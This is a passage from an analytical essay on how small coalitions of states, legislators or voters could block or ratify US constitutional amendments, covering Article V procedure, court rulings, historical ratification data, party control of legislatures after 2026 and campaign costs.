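| **Total** | | **183** |

So 183 state senators could block an amendment that every other legislator supported. They are 2.5% of the country's state legislators and one in every 1.9 million Americans.

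Texas belongs on this list, although it is the second most populous state, because its senate has only 31 seats. A Texas senator represents about a million people, more than live in Wyoming, whose senate is the same size. In the 13 least populous states, blocking takes 223 legislators, partly because North Dakota has 47 senators and Montana 50. The states with the fewest voters to persuade are often not the ones with the fewest legislators to persuade. (Neither number measures what it costs to win a legislator over.)

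### Ties

The count of 183 is based on a tied vote defeating the amendment, which doesn't always happen. In 1937 the Kansas Senate split 20 to 20 on the Child Labor Amendment, which would have let Congress regulate the work of people under 18. The lieutenant governor, who presided, broke the tie in favor of ratification. The 20 senators who had voted no joined other legislators in a lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court as *Coleman v. Miller* (1939). The justices couldn't agree on whether they had the authority to decide if he could cast that vote, and as Gehring notes, this in practice let his vote stand.

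If someone broke every tie in favor of ratification, blockers would need 188 senators instead of 183. They would probably need only 184. Of the 11 states sure of a place on the list, five have senates with an even number of seats. In Alaska, Arizona, New Hampshire and Oregon, the senators elect one of themselves to preside, so no outsider can break a tie. In Vermont, the lieutenant governor presides and can break a tie.

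Nebraska's legislature has a single chamber of 49 members, so it takes 25 to ratify an amendment and 25 to block it. No state needs fewer legislators to ratify, but blocking takes more legislators than in many other states because there is no second chamber where an amendment can fail.

### States that require more than a majority

Blocking is easier in a legislature that requires more than a majority to ratify. Gehring's list for 2016 has four such states: Alabama and Illinois require three fifths of the elected members of each chamber, Kansas two thirds of each, and Colorado two thirds in the House only. Under these rules, 14 of the 40 Kansas senators or 15 of the 35 Alabama senators could block ratification in their state. Both senates would then be among the 13 chambers where the fewest legislators can block, which would lower the total needed to block an amendment from 183 legislators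 to 178. Ratifying would take 2,464 legislators instead of 2,430.

The Kansas rule may no longer be binding. It was part of the state constitution, and the courts have long held that a state's constitution can't restrict a power that Article V gives to its legislature. The Kansas Attorney General (2019) concluded that the two-thirds requirement was only "precatory", meaning a request rather than a command, but that the legislature could adopt the same requirement as its own rule.

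Two Kansas legislators then sued the leaders of their House and Senate for applying it, and in November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled for them in its *Memorandum and Order* (2025). The case concerned requests for a constitutional convention, which the same clause covered. Judge Toby Crouse held that the power to make such requests does not come from state law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Tosses Kansas Law on US Constitutional Conventions* (2025). That reasoning fits ratification at least as well, since *Hawke v. Smith* was about ratification. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *SCR 1617* (2026), a memorandum by the legislature's lawyers, describes the whole provision as held unconstitutional.

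The memorandum concerned a proposal to ask Kansas voters to replace the two-thirds requirement with a simple majority. Testimony to the Kansas Legislature (2026) pointed out that this would repeat the mistake, because the state constitution would still govern how legislators vote on federal amendments. A Senate committee agreed and removed all mention of federal amendments from the new text, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 1617* (2026).

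The decision does not conflict with John Paul Stevens's 1975 ruling, which let the Illinois legislature require three fifths. In the same case he struck down a clause of the Illinois constitution that made legislators wait for an election before ratifying. Whether a requirement is valid depends on whether the legislature or the state constitution imposed it. Both Illinois chambers have the three-fifths requirement in their own rules, and Colorado's requirement is a House rule. For Alabama, Gehring cites the state constitution and a House rule but no Senate rule, so the Senate's requirement looks as weak as the one in Kansas. Without those two requirements, the number of senators needed to block goes back to 183.

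A chamber can change a rule it has made for itself. If a majority can repeal the requirement before the vote, the minority has a veto only while the majority leaves the requirement in place.

The requirements barely change the voters' shares. None of the four states is among the 13 smallest, so the minimum for blocking stays at 1.1%. Applying all the requirements raises the minimum for ratifying from 10.1% to about 10.4%.

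### Limits, not forecasts

To block an amendment with 1.1% of the voters, opponents would have to live in the right half of the districts in the right 13 states, win each of those districts by a vote or so, and have no support anywhere else. Opponents spread evenly over the country would lose every district unless they made up at least half the population. The figure of 183 senators is just as artificial, since that many legislators spread evenly over the country's 99 legislative chambers would average fewer than two per chamber.

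Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments* makes a similar objection to Scalia's 2% figure. It argues that the expected share needed to block an amendment is just above 25% of the population, and that there is little reason to think the smallest states would be the ones to object. This is a fair objection if the 2% is taken as a prediction, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the 25% counts all the residents of 13 average states and Scalia counted only half the residents of 13 small ones. By Scalia's method, blocking an amendment in 13 average states would take 13% of the population, or 6.5% with nested majorities. So even without any bias toward small states, a fairly small minority could block an amendment if it lived in the right places.

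Presidential elections give some idea of how close real votes come to such limits. Miller took the two-candidate elections since 1828 and shifted every state's vote by the same amount until the winner changed. On average, the candidate with the advantage could win with about 49.2% of the vote, far above 25%. A candidate with more than 52% had almost no chance of losing.

The exception was 1860, when Abraham Lincoln won most of the northern states by modest margins and got no votes in much of the South, where he wasn't on the ballot. Miller calculates that Lincoln would still have won if his opponents' supporters, about three fifths of the voters, had all united behind one candidate. A country that divides sharply by region can come much closer to the mathematical limit than it normally does.

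Presidential candidates are also an imperfect guide because they try to get as many votes as they can, rather than win with as few as possible. A group that wanted only to block an amendment could ignore 37 states and every district it didn't need in the other 13.

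## What must be agreed before the states vote

The 38 smallest states can ratify an amendment on their own, but they can't get one through Congress without votes from larger states. House seats are apportioned by population, so these states hold fewer than the two thirds needed.

### The House

The House has 435 members, so the two-thirds needed to propose an amendment is 290 votes if everyone votes. Under the apportionment that followed the 2020 census, the 38 smallest states hold 178 seats and the 12 largest hold 257. If every member from the 38 smallest states voted for an amendment, it would still need 112 votes from the 12 largest, or 44% of their members.

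A resident of Wyoming has about 1.3 times as much representation in the House as a Californian, but 67 times as much say in ratification. The House therefore raises the number of people who must agree to an amendment. Ratification can rest on as little as 10.1% of voters, while passing the House requires at least a bare majority in each of 290 districts, or about a third of the country's voters.

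Poor attendance could reduce the number of votes needed, since the rule is two thirds of the members voting. The 178 members from the small states would be enough if no more than 267 members voted, so at least 168 of the large states' members would have to stay away. Such a large absence is very unlikely for a vote on a constitutional amendment.

In practice, votes under the two-thirds rule split more by party than by state size. On 2 September 2026 the House voted 212 to 206 for an amendment fixing the Supreme Court at nine justices, according to CBS News' *House rejects GOP constitutional amendment to limit Supreme Court to 9 justices* (2026). With 418 members voting, the amendment needed 279 votes, so it fell 67 short. McNeil (2026) reported in *House fails to pass “partisan power grab by MAGA” to freeze Supreme* that every Republican who voted supported it, but only one Democrat did.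 A party with a bare majority of the House needs about 70 votes from the other side to pass an amendment, whichever states its own members represent.

### The Senate

The small states have enough senators to pass a proposed amendment in the Senate on their own. If all 100 senators vote, a proposal needs 67 votes, and the 38 smallest states have 76 senators. Even the 34 smallest have 68, although only 31.5% of US residents live in those states, according to the Census Bureau's July 2025 estimates.

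It takes 34 senators to block a proposal. The 17 smallest states have that many, and they hold 25.2 million people, or 7.4% of residents. That is more than the 4.4% whose states can prevent ratification, but blocking a proposal in the Senate takes far fewer officials, because blocking ratification takes at least 183 state senators. Opponents in Congress do have to be present for the vote. A vote of 66 to 34 fails, but if one of the 34 is absent, 66 out of 99 is exactly two thirds and the proposal passes.

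The two chambers can easily disagree. In 1982 the Senate approved a balanced budget amendment by 69 to 31, but the House then voted 236 to 187 for its own version, which fell short of two thirds. Rogers (2007), in *The Other Way to Amend the Constitution*, puts the shortfall at 54 votes, but that figure counts members who didn't vote. Counting only the 423 who voted, the shortfall was 46.

### A convention

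The framers added the convention route because they feared that Congress would refuse to propose amendments the country needed. George Mason of Virginia raised the problem on 15 September 1787, two days before the delegates signed the Constitution. He said that if the government became oppressive, the people would never get the right amendments from it. The delegates then approved the convention route unanimously.

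The 34 smallest states, which have only 31.5% of residents, can require a convention. This doesn't change the share needed to amend the Constitution, because 38 states must still ratify whatever the convention proposes, and the 34 that apply can be among them. If the small states could control the convention, the minimum would go back to 40.3% of residents, or 10.1% of voters, and nobody in the 12 largest states would have to agree.

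Whether small states could control a convention for proposing amendments depends on its voting rule, which Article V does not specify. If each state had one vote, as at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, and a simple majority decided, 26 states could propose an amendment. The 26 least populous states have 17.5% of residents.

Members of Congress have proposed other rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments*, they introduced 50 bills on the subject between 1968 and 1992. Early bills tended to give each state one delegate per House member and let a simple majority propose amendments. Later bills added two delegates per state, to match its senators, and usually required two thirds. Most had delegates vote as individuals. The Senate passed two of the bills, in 1971 and 1973, but the House never voted on any.

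The choice of rule makes a large difference to the 38 smallest states:

| Voting rule | Votes needed | Votes of the 38 smallest states | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, simple majority | 26 of 50 | 38 | none |
| One vote per state, two thirds | 34 of 50 | 38 | none |
| Delegates match House seats, simple majority | 218 of 435 | 178 | 40 |
| Delegates match House and Senate seats, simple majority | 268 of 535 | 254 | 14 |
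| Delegates match House and Senate seats, two thirds | 357 of 535 | 254 | 103 |

Under the rule in the last row, the small states would find it almost as hard to win a convention as to win the House, where they are 112 votes short.

It is also unsettled who would choose the convention's voting rule. Rogers thinks the convention would choose its own, as the one in Philadelphia did, but concedes that this might produce an unfair result. That approach also leaves open how the delegates would vote on the rule itself. Madison accepted the convention route in 1787 but warned that a convention's form might cause difficulties.

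Congress also has to decide whether enough states have applied for a convention. Every state except Hawaii has applied at some time, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Article V Convention (Convention of States)* (2024), but on different subjects and in different decades. Rogers would count the applications on each subject separately. By that method the states have come close twice, with 33 applications by 1969 to undo the Supreme Court's rulings requiring districts of equal population and 32 by 1983 to require a balanced budget.

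The law professor Michael Stokes Paulsen would count applications on different subjects together. In *A General Theory of Article V* (1993), he argued that Congress was already obliged to call a convention, and that the convention could propose amendments on anything. Hanke and Walker (2026), in *It is time for a state to take Congress to court*, want a state to sue for a convention on the national debt, and cite a count of 39 states with active applications in 1979. But only 30 of those applications were about federal finances, and the other nine had no stated subject. Their claim therefore fails unless general applications count toward a convention on a particular topic.

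Congress has never accepted that enough states have applied for a convention. Article V requires it to call one once they have, but *Article V Amending the Constitution* (2022), part of the official Constitution Annotated, says the Supreme Court is unlikely to order Congress to act. Most bills on conventions would have required both chambers to pass a resolution declaring that enough states had applied. Under that procedure, a simple majority of the House could prevent a convention by voting the resolution down. If every member voted, representatives of the 38 smallest states would need 40 votes from the other 12 to pass it. The convention route would therefore weaken the House's check without removing it, unless a court ordered Congress to act.

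Many people oppose a convention because they fear it would propose far more than the states asked for. Rogers replies that 38 states would still have to ratify each amendment, and that this would prove its popularity. But those 38 states may hold only two fifths of the population, so ratification would not necessarily show that most Americans support an amendment.

### Proposals without a deadline

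The House can check a proposed amendment only when it votes on it. If Congress sets no deadline, the states can still ratify the proposal long after the members who passed it have left office.

In 1789 the First Congress proposed what is now the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. Paulsen counts six ratifications in its first years and only one, by Ohio in 1873, in the century that followed. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student at the University of Texas, argued in a term paper that the states could still ratify it. He got a C, and began writing to state legislators. Public anger at congressional pay raises drove much of the remaining support. On 7 May 1992 Michigan, which was not yet a state when Congress proposed the amendment 202 years earlier, became the 38th to ratify it.

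Several leading members of Congress doubted that such an old proposal could still be ratified, and a Supreme Court ruling gave them some support. In *Dillon v. Gloss* (1921), the man who had transported liquor a day after Prohibition began also argued that the Eighteenth Amendment was invalid because Congress had put a deadline in it. The Court ruled that Congress may set a deadline, and added that ratification must in any case come within a reasonable time, because proposal and ratification are steps in a single effort and should reflect agreement across the country in the same period.

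The comment about a reasonable time wasn't needed to decide the case, so it doesn't bind later courts. Paulsen also finds its reasoning weak. He compares a proposal to an ordinary law, which stays in force until somebody repeals it, and points out that the need for an amendment can grow with time. Madison thought in 1789 that Congress was unlikely to abuse its power over its own pay, and voters two centuries later disagreed. The Justice Department also concluded in 1992 that a proposal without a deadline remains open.

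In *Coleman v. Miller* (1939), the lawsuit over the tied vote in the Kansas Senate, the Supreme Court gave a different answer. The child labor proposal was 13 years old when Kansas ratified it, and the Court left it to Congress to decide whether that was too late. The House elected by today's voters has no say under the Justice Department's view, but if *Coleman* is right, it can reject an old proposal even after 38 states have ratified it, which restores some of the check.

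The Twenty-seventh Amendment didn't settle this. The Archivist certified it without waiting for Congress, and Congress then accepted it by 99 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 3 in the House. In 1962 the Supreme Court still described *Coleman* as a ruling on how long proposals stay open for ratification, but Justia's *Judicial Review Under Article V* notes that lower federal courts have since decided some ratification disputes themselves.

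*Examining Proposed Constitutional Amendments* (Jipping, 2023) lists four other proposals without deadlines that are still before the states. They concern the size of the House (1789), titles of nobility (1810), the protection of slavery (1861) and child labor (1924). If the Justice Department is right, 38 states could ratify any of them without going back to Congress. A group with its own aim would gain little from this, because it would have to accept the old wording.

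Congress is also unlikely to leave many more proposals open indefinitely. It has attached a seven-year deadline to nearly every proposal since 1917. The Constitution Annotated lists the Nineteenth Amendment as the only exception, but the child labor proposal of 1924 had no deadline either. Even seven years allows time for three or four House elections, so control of the House can change while the states are deciding.

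Paulsen thinks Congress could also withdraw a proposal, by a two-thirds vote of each chamber, before the 38th state ratifies it. The 34 senators from the 17 smallest states could block the withdrawal even if every other member of Congress voted for it.

### Ratifying once and refusing every time

Supporters also have an advantage over time in the states, because a legislature that refuses to ratify can still do so at any later session, as Kansas did in 1937, whereas a ratification may be permanent. If it is, supporters have to win each of 38 legislatures only once, while opponents have to keep at least 13 legislatures from ratifying at every session until the deadline, if there is one.

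Suppose each of the 50 legislatures has an even chance of favoring an amendment at any session, regardless of what it did before. On average, 25 favor it at any session, fewer than the 38 needed to ratify. If ratifications are permanent, though, an average of 25 states will have ratified after one session, 37.5 after two and nearly 44 after three. If every legislature that turned against the amendment could withdraw its ratification, the average would stay at 25, and the chance of reaching 38 at any given session would be about one in 6,500.

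Real legislatures change their minds less often than the ones in this example. A state governed by the same party for decades may refuse to ratify for just as long, so the example exaggerates how fast ratifications accumulate. But it shows how much depends on whether states may rescind, or withdraw, a ratification.

The main precedent for whether a state can change its vote is the Fourteenth Amendment. New Jersey and Ohio ratified it and then rescinded. Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina rejected it and then ratified. In 1868 Congress declared the amendment adopted and counted all five states in favor, so states could reverse a rejection but not a ratification.

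This precedent probably would not hold today. The Constitution Annotated points out that the three southern states changed their minds only after Congress directed them to form new governments. *Coleman* cited the events of 1868 as a reason to leave such questions to Congress, not as proof that a state can never rescind.

More recent opinion mostly favors letting states rescind until an amendment has enough ratifications. A federal judge in Idaho ruled that way in 1981, in a dispute over the Equal Rights Amendment, which five states had ratified and then tried to rescind. He reasoned that allowing a state to withdraw gives a truer picture of opinion there. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside the next year because the dispute was moot, so the ruling isn't binding. Most of the bills on conventions contained the same rule. Paulsen also supports it, by comparing ratifications to ordinary laws.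 He argues that a legislature can repeal what it has passed, and that all 38 ratifications must be in force at the same time.

None of them would let a state withdraw after the 38th ratification. After that, repealing the amendment takes another amendment, which any 13 states can block.

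## Who has actually ratified and blocked amendments

For most of the country's history, states with less than half the population could have ratified an amendment by themselves, but they have never done so. The closest case was the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1992, when the first 38 states to ratify it had almost 60% of the population.

### The populations behind 17 amendments

For each amendment after the Bill of Rights, Suber added up the populations of the states in the order they ratified it, usually using the previous census. He recorded the total when three quarters of the states had ratified, when the government proclaimed the amendment, and when the last state to ratify did so. For the 16 amendments from the Eleventh to the Twenty-sixth, the averages were 79.6%, 82.6% and 89.1%. The first average is the one to compare with the minimum ratifying share, because later ratifications aren't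 needed for an amendment to pass.

Suber's lowest figures were 62.5% for Prohibition and 70.3% for the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which deals with presidential disability and succession. The figures for the other 14 amendments were above 75%.

The figure for Prohibition is too low. Suber took the order of ratification from the United States Code and warned that authorities disagree about it, and three of the lists in *The Possibility of Federalist Minority Amendment* need correcting:

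- The Prohibition list leaves out Illinois and Indiana, which both ratified on 14 January 1919, two days before the amendment became law. Including them makes Nebraska the 36th state, which is the usual account, instead of Wyoming. The first 36 states then held 68.0% of the population in 1920.
- The list for the Fifteenth Amendment leaves out Alabama and so stops at 27 states, when it took 28 to ratify.
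- The list for the Twentieth Amendment runs to 39 states, when 36 were enough. Four states ratified on the deciding day, and Missouri usually counts as the 36th.

The three corrections happen to cancel out, so the average is still 79.6%. The table below includes the corrections and adds the Twenty-seventh Amendment, using the 1990 census.

| Amendment | Subject | Population share of the first three quarters of states |
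|---|---|---|
| Eleventh | Lawsuits against states | 76.8% |
| Twelfth | Electing the President and Vice President | 82.8% |
| Thirteenth | Abolition of slavery | 87.8% |
| Fourteenth | Citizenship and equal protection | 77.6% |
| Fifteenth | Voting regardless of race | 84.3% |
| Sixteenth | Income tax | 78.6% |
| Seventeenth | Direct election of senators | 81.3% |
| Eighteenth | Prohibition | 68.0% |
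| Nineteenth | Votes for women | 81.2% |
| Twentieth | Start of terms of office | 80.5% |
| Twenty-first | Repeal of Prohibition | 83.4% |
| Twenty-second | Two-term limit for presidents | 79.9% |
| Twenty-third | Presidential votes for the District of Columbia | 76.0% |
| Twenty-fourth | Ban on poll taxes in federal elections | 78.2% |
| Twenty-fifth | Presidential disability and succession | 70.3% |
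| Twenty-sixth | Voting at 18 | 86.1% |
| Twenty-seventh | Congressional pay | 59.8% |
| **Average** | | **78.4%** |

The Twenty-seventh Amendment has the lowest share because five of the nine largest states (California, New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and New Jersey) were not among the first 38 to ratify it. They held 32% of the population. New Jersey ratified on the same day as Michigan, the 38th state, and two of the others followed within two months. By 2016, 46 states had ratified, with 84.5% of the population on the 1990 figures. The low share therefore reflects timing more than opposition in the large states.

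The share of Americans living in the states that ratified the 27th Amendment may be slightly lower than the official count implies. Kentucky ratified it in 1792, but the official count in 1992 left this out. If Kentucky's vote counts, the amendment reached 38 states two days before Michigan voted, and those 38 states held 57.6% of the population.

If the ratifying states were chosen at random, they would hold about 76% of the population on average. The actual average is slightly higher, so the states that ratified first have been, if anything, slightly more populous than the rest.

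Like the minimum shares, these figures count residents, not supporters. An earlier writer, William Livingston, assumed that opponents in the ratifying states and supporters in the other states cancel out, but Suber declined to do so. Ohio accounts for 5.5 of the 68 percentage points for Prohibition, even though its voters rejected the amendment after their legislature had ratified it.

Another reason the shares are so high is that proposals that appealed only to small states would rarely have won two thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives.

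### Proposals that failed

Suber used the term "superminority veto" for cases where states with less than a quarter of the population defeat an amendment. He found none among the amendments that Congress proposed but the states did not ratify.

His best evidence came from the Equal Rights Amendment. Thirty-five states had ratified it when the extended deadline passed on 30 June 1982. The other 15 held 29.9% of the population by his 1980 figures, or 28.0% by the 1970 census. If the five attempts to withdraw a ratification were valid, the share outside the ratifying states rises to about 35%. The smallest group of states that could have blocked an amendment in 1980 held 4.3% of the population, about one-seventh of the share held by the 15 states that did not ratify.

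This surprised Suber, who wrote in 1999 that he had been sure "rural conservatives in numerous thinly-populated states" had defeated the Equal Rights Amendment over the objections of a few very populous ones. He also remembered a poll in which more than three quarters of Americans supported it, but the tables in Jane Mansbridge's *Why We Lost the ERA* contained no such poll.

Nevada ratified the Equal Rights Amendment in 2017, Illinois in 2018 and Virginia in 2020, all after the 1982 deadline. The 12 states that have never ratified it hold 26.0% of US residents by the July 2025 population estimates. The share living in states that haven't ratified has fallen by only about four percentage points since 1982, even though Illinois and Virginia are large, because Florida, Georgia, North Carolina and Arizona have grown so much.

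Two other proposals failed by wider margins. The Child Labor Amendment of 1924 won ratification in 28 of the 48 states, and the other 20 held 44% of the population in 1930. A proposal to give the District of Columbia full representation in Congress, which Suber left out of his count, expired in 1985 with 16 ratifications. The other 34 states held 71% of the population.

Suber's test is stricter for amendments than for vetoes, though. For amendments that passed, he counted only as many states as were needed to ratify. For the Equal Rights Amendment, he counted all 15 states that held out, although 13 were enough to block it. Without Florida and Illinois, the remaining 13 held only 20% of the population. By the same method, the 13 smallest states that refused the Child Labor Amendment held 15.5%. That amendment would still have failed if New York, Texas, Massachusetts and four others had ratified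 it.

Fifteen or twenty percent of the population is far more than a sliver, but it is below Suber's threshold of 25%. Thirteen states fall below that threshold if they are even slightly smaller than average, since 13 average states out of 50 hold 26% of the population.

### State size and ratification

If the smallest states acted as a group, they would usually take the same side on an amendment. Twelve of the 13 smallest states ratified the Equal Rights Amendment by 1982, all except Nevada, though Idaho and South Dakota tried to withdraw after ratifying. Nine of the 12 largest states also ratified it, but only 14 of the 25 in between did.

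Region explains this pattern better than size. Ten of the 15 holdouts were southern states, from Virginia to Oklahoma, and most of these were mid-sized. Twelve of the 15 holdouts (80%) were outside the 12 largest states, compared with 76% of all states, a difference of less than one holdout. Suber thought in 1999 that size was part of the explanation, because most of the holdouts were "lighly populated" (his spelling).

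Twelve amendments, the Sixteenth through the Twenty-seventh, have been adopted since the country reached 48 states in 1912. A broader test of whether state size matters is to count how many of the 12 least populous states, and how many of the 12 most populous, were among the first three quarters of states to ratify each one. If size made no difference, about 75% of each group would be among them.

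The result is 76% for the smallest states, 79% for the largest and 73% for those in between, differences too small to mean much. Only six of the 12 smallest states were among the first 36 to ratify the income tax amendment, but 11 of the 12 were among the states that completed ratification of each of the three amendments adopted between 1951 and 1964. The largest states were slowest on the Twenty-fifth and Twenty-seventh Amendments, when only seven of the 12 ratified early enough to count toward the number required.

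The test gives no evidence that small states have used their extra weight to push amendments through or hold them up. But ratification speed is an imperfect measure of support, since it also depends on when a legislature meets, and the test doesn't cover proposals that never passed Congress.

### Parties divide the small states

The smallest states have little in common besides their size. In the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump won seven of the 13 least populous states (Wyoming, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, West Virginia and Nebraska), and Kamala Harris won the other six (Vermont, Delaware, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire and Hawaii). It is hard to imagine Wyoming and Vermont both disagreeing with the rest of the country on an issue, unless it concerns small states as such.

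A more realistic minimum therefore uses states that tend to agree. The 13 smallest states that Trump won hold 25.6 million people, or 7.5% of US residents. Nevada is the largest of them, and the group also includes Idaho, Mississippi, Kansas, Arkansas and Iowa. The 13 smallest states that Harris won hold 42.4 million people, or 12.4%. Her total is higher because she won only 19 states, so the 13 smallest include Minnesota, Colorado, Maryland and Massachusetts.

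Dividing the states by party raises the minimum share of Americans needed to block an amendment from 4.4% to 7.5% for one party and 12.4% for the other, still a small minority in both cases.

Party makes a bigger difference to ratification. Trump won 31 states, seven short of the 38 needed. Together with the seven smallest states that Harris won, they have 61% of US residents. Harris's 19 states and the 19 smallest that Trump won have 57%. Any ratifying coalition that includes all of one party's states would therefore represent a majority of the population.

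### After the November 2026 elections

Presidential results are only a stand-in for party control of the state legislatures, which vote on amendments. Democrats made large gains in those legislatures in November 2026. Silva (2026), in *DLCC Flips More Than 600 Statehouse Seats*, reports that the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, which runs the party's state legislative campaigns, announced that Democrats had captured more than 600 seats and won 12 new majorities.

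*We're Not Talking Enough About Democrats' State Legislative Victories* (Beeton, 2026), citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, lists the 12 chambers Democrats won: both chambers in Arizona, New Hampshire and Wisconsin, the Pennsylvania Senate, and the lower houses of Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Texas. Before the election, Republicans controlled 28 legislatures and Democrats 18. Democrats now control 24 and Republicans 22, counting Nebraska, whose officially nonpartisan legislature has a Republican majority. Georgia, North Carolina and Texas are split between the parties.

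Bipartisan coalitions govern both chambers of Alaska's legislature. Republicans won most of the seats in the House at every election from 2016 to 2024, but a bipartisan coalition governed each time, and it kept control in 2026 (Luchs, 2026, *The bipartisan governing coalition maintained control of the Alaska House of Representatives*). The Senate coalition has shrunk to 11 of the 20 members (Brooks, 2026, *Alaska Senate’s coalition majority shrinks to bare minimum as three Republicans leave*). Ratifying an amendment in the Senate takes 11 votes, so the coalition would need every member's vote to do it alone.

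The new map of legislatures closely follows the presidential map. Democrats control the legislature in all 19 states that Harris won and in five that Trump won (Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin). Republicans control 22 legislatures, all in states that Trump won. Of the 13 least populous states, six now have Republican legislatures and six have Democratic ones, while coalitions control Alaska's.

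Either party can already block any amendment by itself. Blocking takes one chamber in each of 13 states, and Democrats hold at least one chamber in 27 states and Republicans in 25. Neither party is close to being able to ratify an amendment alone. Even counting split legislatures, Democrats would need 11 more states and Republicans 13.

The table compares the two ways of assigning states to parties. For ratification, each group consists of all of a party's states plus the smallest others needed to reach 38.

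| Minimum share of US residents | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| To block, using states the party won in 2024 | 7.5% | 12.4% |
| To block, using states where it holds at least one chamber | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| To ratify, starting with states it won in 2024 | 61.3% | 56.8% |
| To ratify, starting with states where it holds at least one chamber | 56.3% | 74.4% |

The gap between the parties for blocking an amendment has narrowed because Democrats control Nevada and Wisconsin, which are smaller than some of the states they replace. For ratification, Texas, Georgia and North Carolina count for both parties, which greatly raises the Democratic figure.

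In theory, states with less than half the population could ratify a Republican amendment. The party's 22 legislatures represent 31% of US residents, and adding the 16 smallest other states brings the total to 46%. But Massachusetts and Vermont would then have to ratify while Texas, where Republicans hold the Senate, did not, and an amendment with that pattern of support would hardly be a Republican one.

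Late counts and recounts are unlikely to affect the vetoes. In early November, a single undecided race could have tied the North Carolina Senate, where a Democratic lieutenant governor breaks ties, but Republicans would have lost one state at most. Pantazi (2026), in *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor*, calculated from early returns that about 5,000 more votes in the right places would have given Democrats six more chambers across six states. Republicans would still have controlled a chamber in at least 19 states.

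The vetoes depend on party discipline. Legislators of both parties supported many of the amendments that passed, and a party that controls a chamber may let an amendment through. But Republicans could still block an amendment on an issue that divides the parties, because even after the largest Democratic gains in years, they had almost twice as many states as they needed.

### An unused power

Suber anticipated the objection that there is no need to worry about a power small states have never used. He replied that they still have it and can use it in good faith. Wyoming legislators who vote as Wyoming wishes are doing their job, even if three fifths of the country disagrees.

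He also argued that some of the harm had already happened. He was plainly right that every ratification has given some Americans more weight than others. His other example, that states with less than three quarters of the population had ratified two amendments, is weaker because about two in five random groups of 38 states would also hold less than 75%. On the corrected figures, this has happened with three of 17 amendments, fewer than chance would suggest.

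The rest of Suber's reply depends on whether small states ever want something that large states don't. Small states disagree among themselves on most subjects, as they do about presidents. The clearest exception is their own representation, since equal votes in the Senate, two extra electoral votes per state and Article V itself all favor Vermont as much as Wyoming. Suber thought it clear that small states would never ratify an amendment that gave large states more weight, though he hoped most small-state residents would respond to an appeal to fairness.

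We can't tell from the record, because no such amendment has reached the states. The veto may partly explain why, since Congress has little reason to spend time on a proposal that 13 states are sure to reject. In 1969 the House voted 338 to 70 to elect presidents by a national popular vote, which would have removed the small states' extra electoral votes. Southern and small-state senators filibustered the proposal, and it died in the Senate in 1970. Some of them had other reasons to oppose it, so its defeat is only suggestive evidence of the veto's effect, but it does show that an amendment with overwhelming support in the House can fail before it reaches the states.

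Suber's reply is more convincing for blocking than for ratifying. Ratifying an amendment against the wishes of most Americans would require 38 states to agree on the same text, while 13 states can block one by not ratifying it, even if they have different reasons and don't coordinate. New York and Mississippi, for example, both refused the Child Labor Amendment and didn't need an alliance to do so.

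## What makes a state cheap to win

The price of a state is the money or effort campaigners must spend to get the decision they want there when they can't count on the state to agree for its own reasons. Whether the smallest states are bargains depends on what the money buys and on how much an opponent will spend to get the opposite decision.

### Three kinds of cost

Advertising, mail and canvassing cost more where there are more people to reach. If all spending rose with population, the least populous states would be the cheapest to win.

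The cost of lobbying a state legislature depends on how many members it has. Lobbying each one requires meetings, briefings and perhaps campaign donations, whether the district has 3,500 people or a million. By this measure, Alaska, with 20 senators, and Texas, with 31, are both cheap places to block an amendment, despite Texas's much larger population.

Other costs are much the same in every state, whether Wyoming or California. A campaign needs a lawyer who knows the local rules on ratification and someone who knows which committee chair can block a resolution. It also has to plan around legislative calendars, since Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold regular sessions only every other year.

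The gap between ratifying and blocking depends heavily on which cost dominates:

| What the cost follows | Cheapest 38 states to ratify | Cheapest 13 states to block | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 137.8 million | 15.1 million | 9.1 |
| Legislators | 2,430 | 183 | 13.3 |
| States | 38 | 13 | 2.9 |

Real campaigns pay to set up in a state, to reach its residents, and to lobby. Leaving lobbying aside, if setting up in a state costs as much as reaching a million residents, winning the 38 smallest states would cost 6.3 times as much as winning the 13 smallest. California would cost about 25 times as much as Wyoming, although it has 67 times as many people. A higher fixed cost reduces how much a campaigner saves by choosing small states.

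The cost per resident varies too. Much of New Hampshire gets its television from Boston, and northern Delaware from Philadelphia, so anyone buying broadcast ads to reach those viewers also pays to reach many people in other states.

### Winning seats

Campaigners who can't persuade a legislator can try to elect a different one. Candidates have to reach voters, so this is mostly a cost per resident. Spending doesn't follow district size exactly, because a close race attracts more money than a safe one, but the differences in size are enormous. These are the average numbers of residents per seat, using the July 2025 populations:

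| State | Residents per senator | Residents per lower-house member |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 17,000 | 8,500 |
| Wyoming | 19,000 | 9,500 |
| Vermont | 21,500 | 4,300 |
| Alaska | 36,900 | 18,400 |
| New Hampshire | 59,000 | 3,500 |
| California | 984,000 | 492,000 |
| Texas | 1,023,000 | 211,000 |

(Where a district elects several members, each candidate has to reach more people than the average suggests.)

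A Texas state senator represents 54 times as many people as a Wyoming state senator. Texas is therefore easy to win by persuading the 16 senators needed for a majority, but very hard to win by replacing them.

A campaigner pays only for the seats that have to change hands, which may be few. The coalition that runs the Alaska Senate would lose its majority if it lost one seat. By Pantazi's count, Democrats narrowly missed winning six chambers in November 2026, by fewer than 850 votes on average. But nobody knew before the election which races would be that close, so a party that wanted to be sure of winning them would have had to spend money in many others too.

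The three measures of how easy a state is to win can differ widely, as they do in New Hampshire. It is one of the least populous states, but because its House has 400 members, a lobbyist seeking ratification must persuade more legislators there than in any other state.

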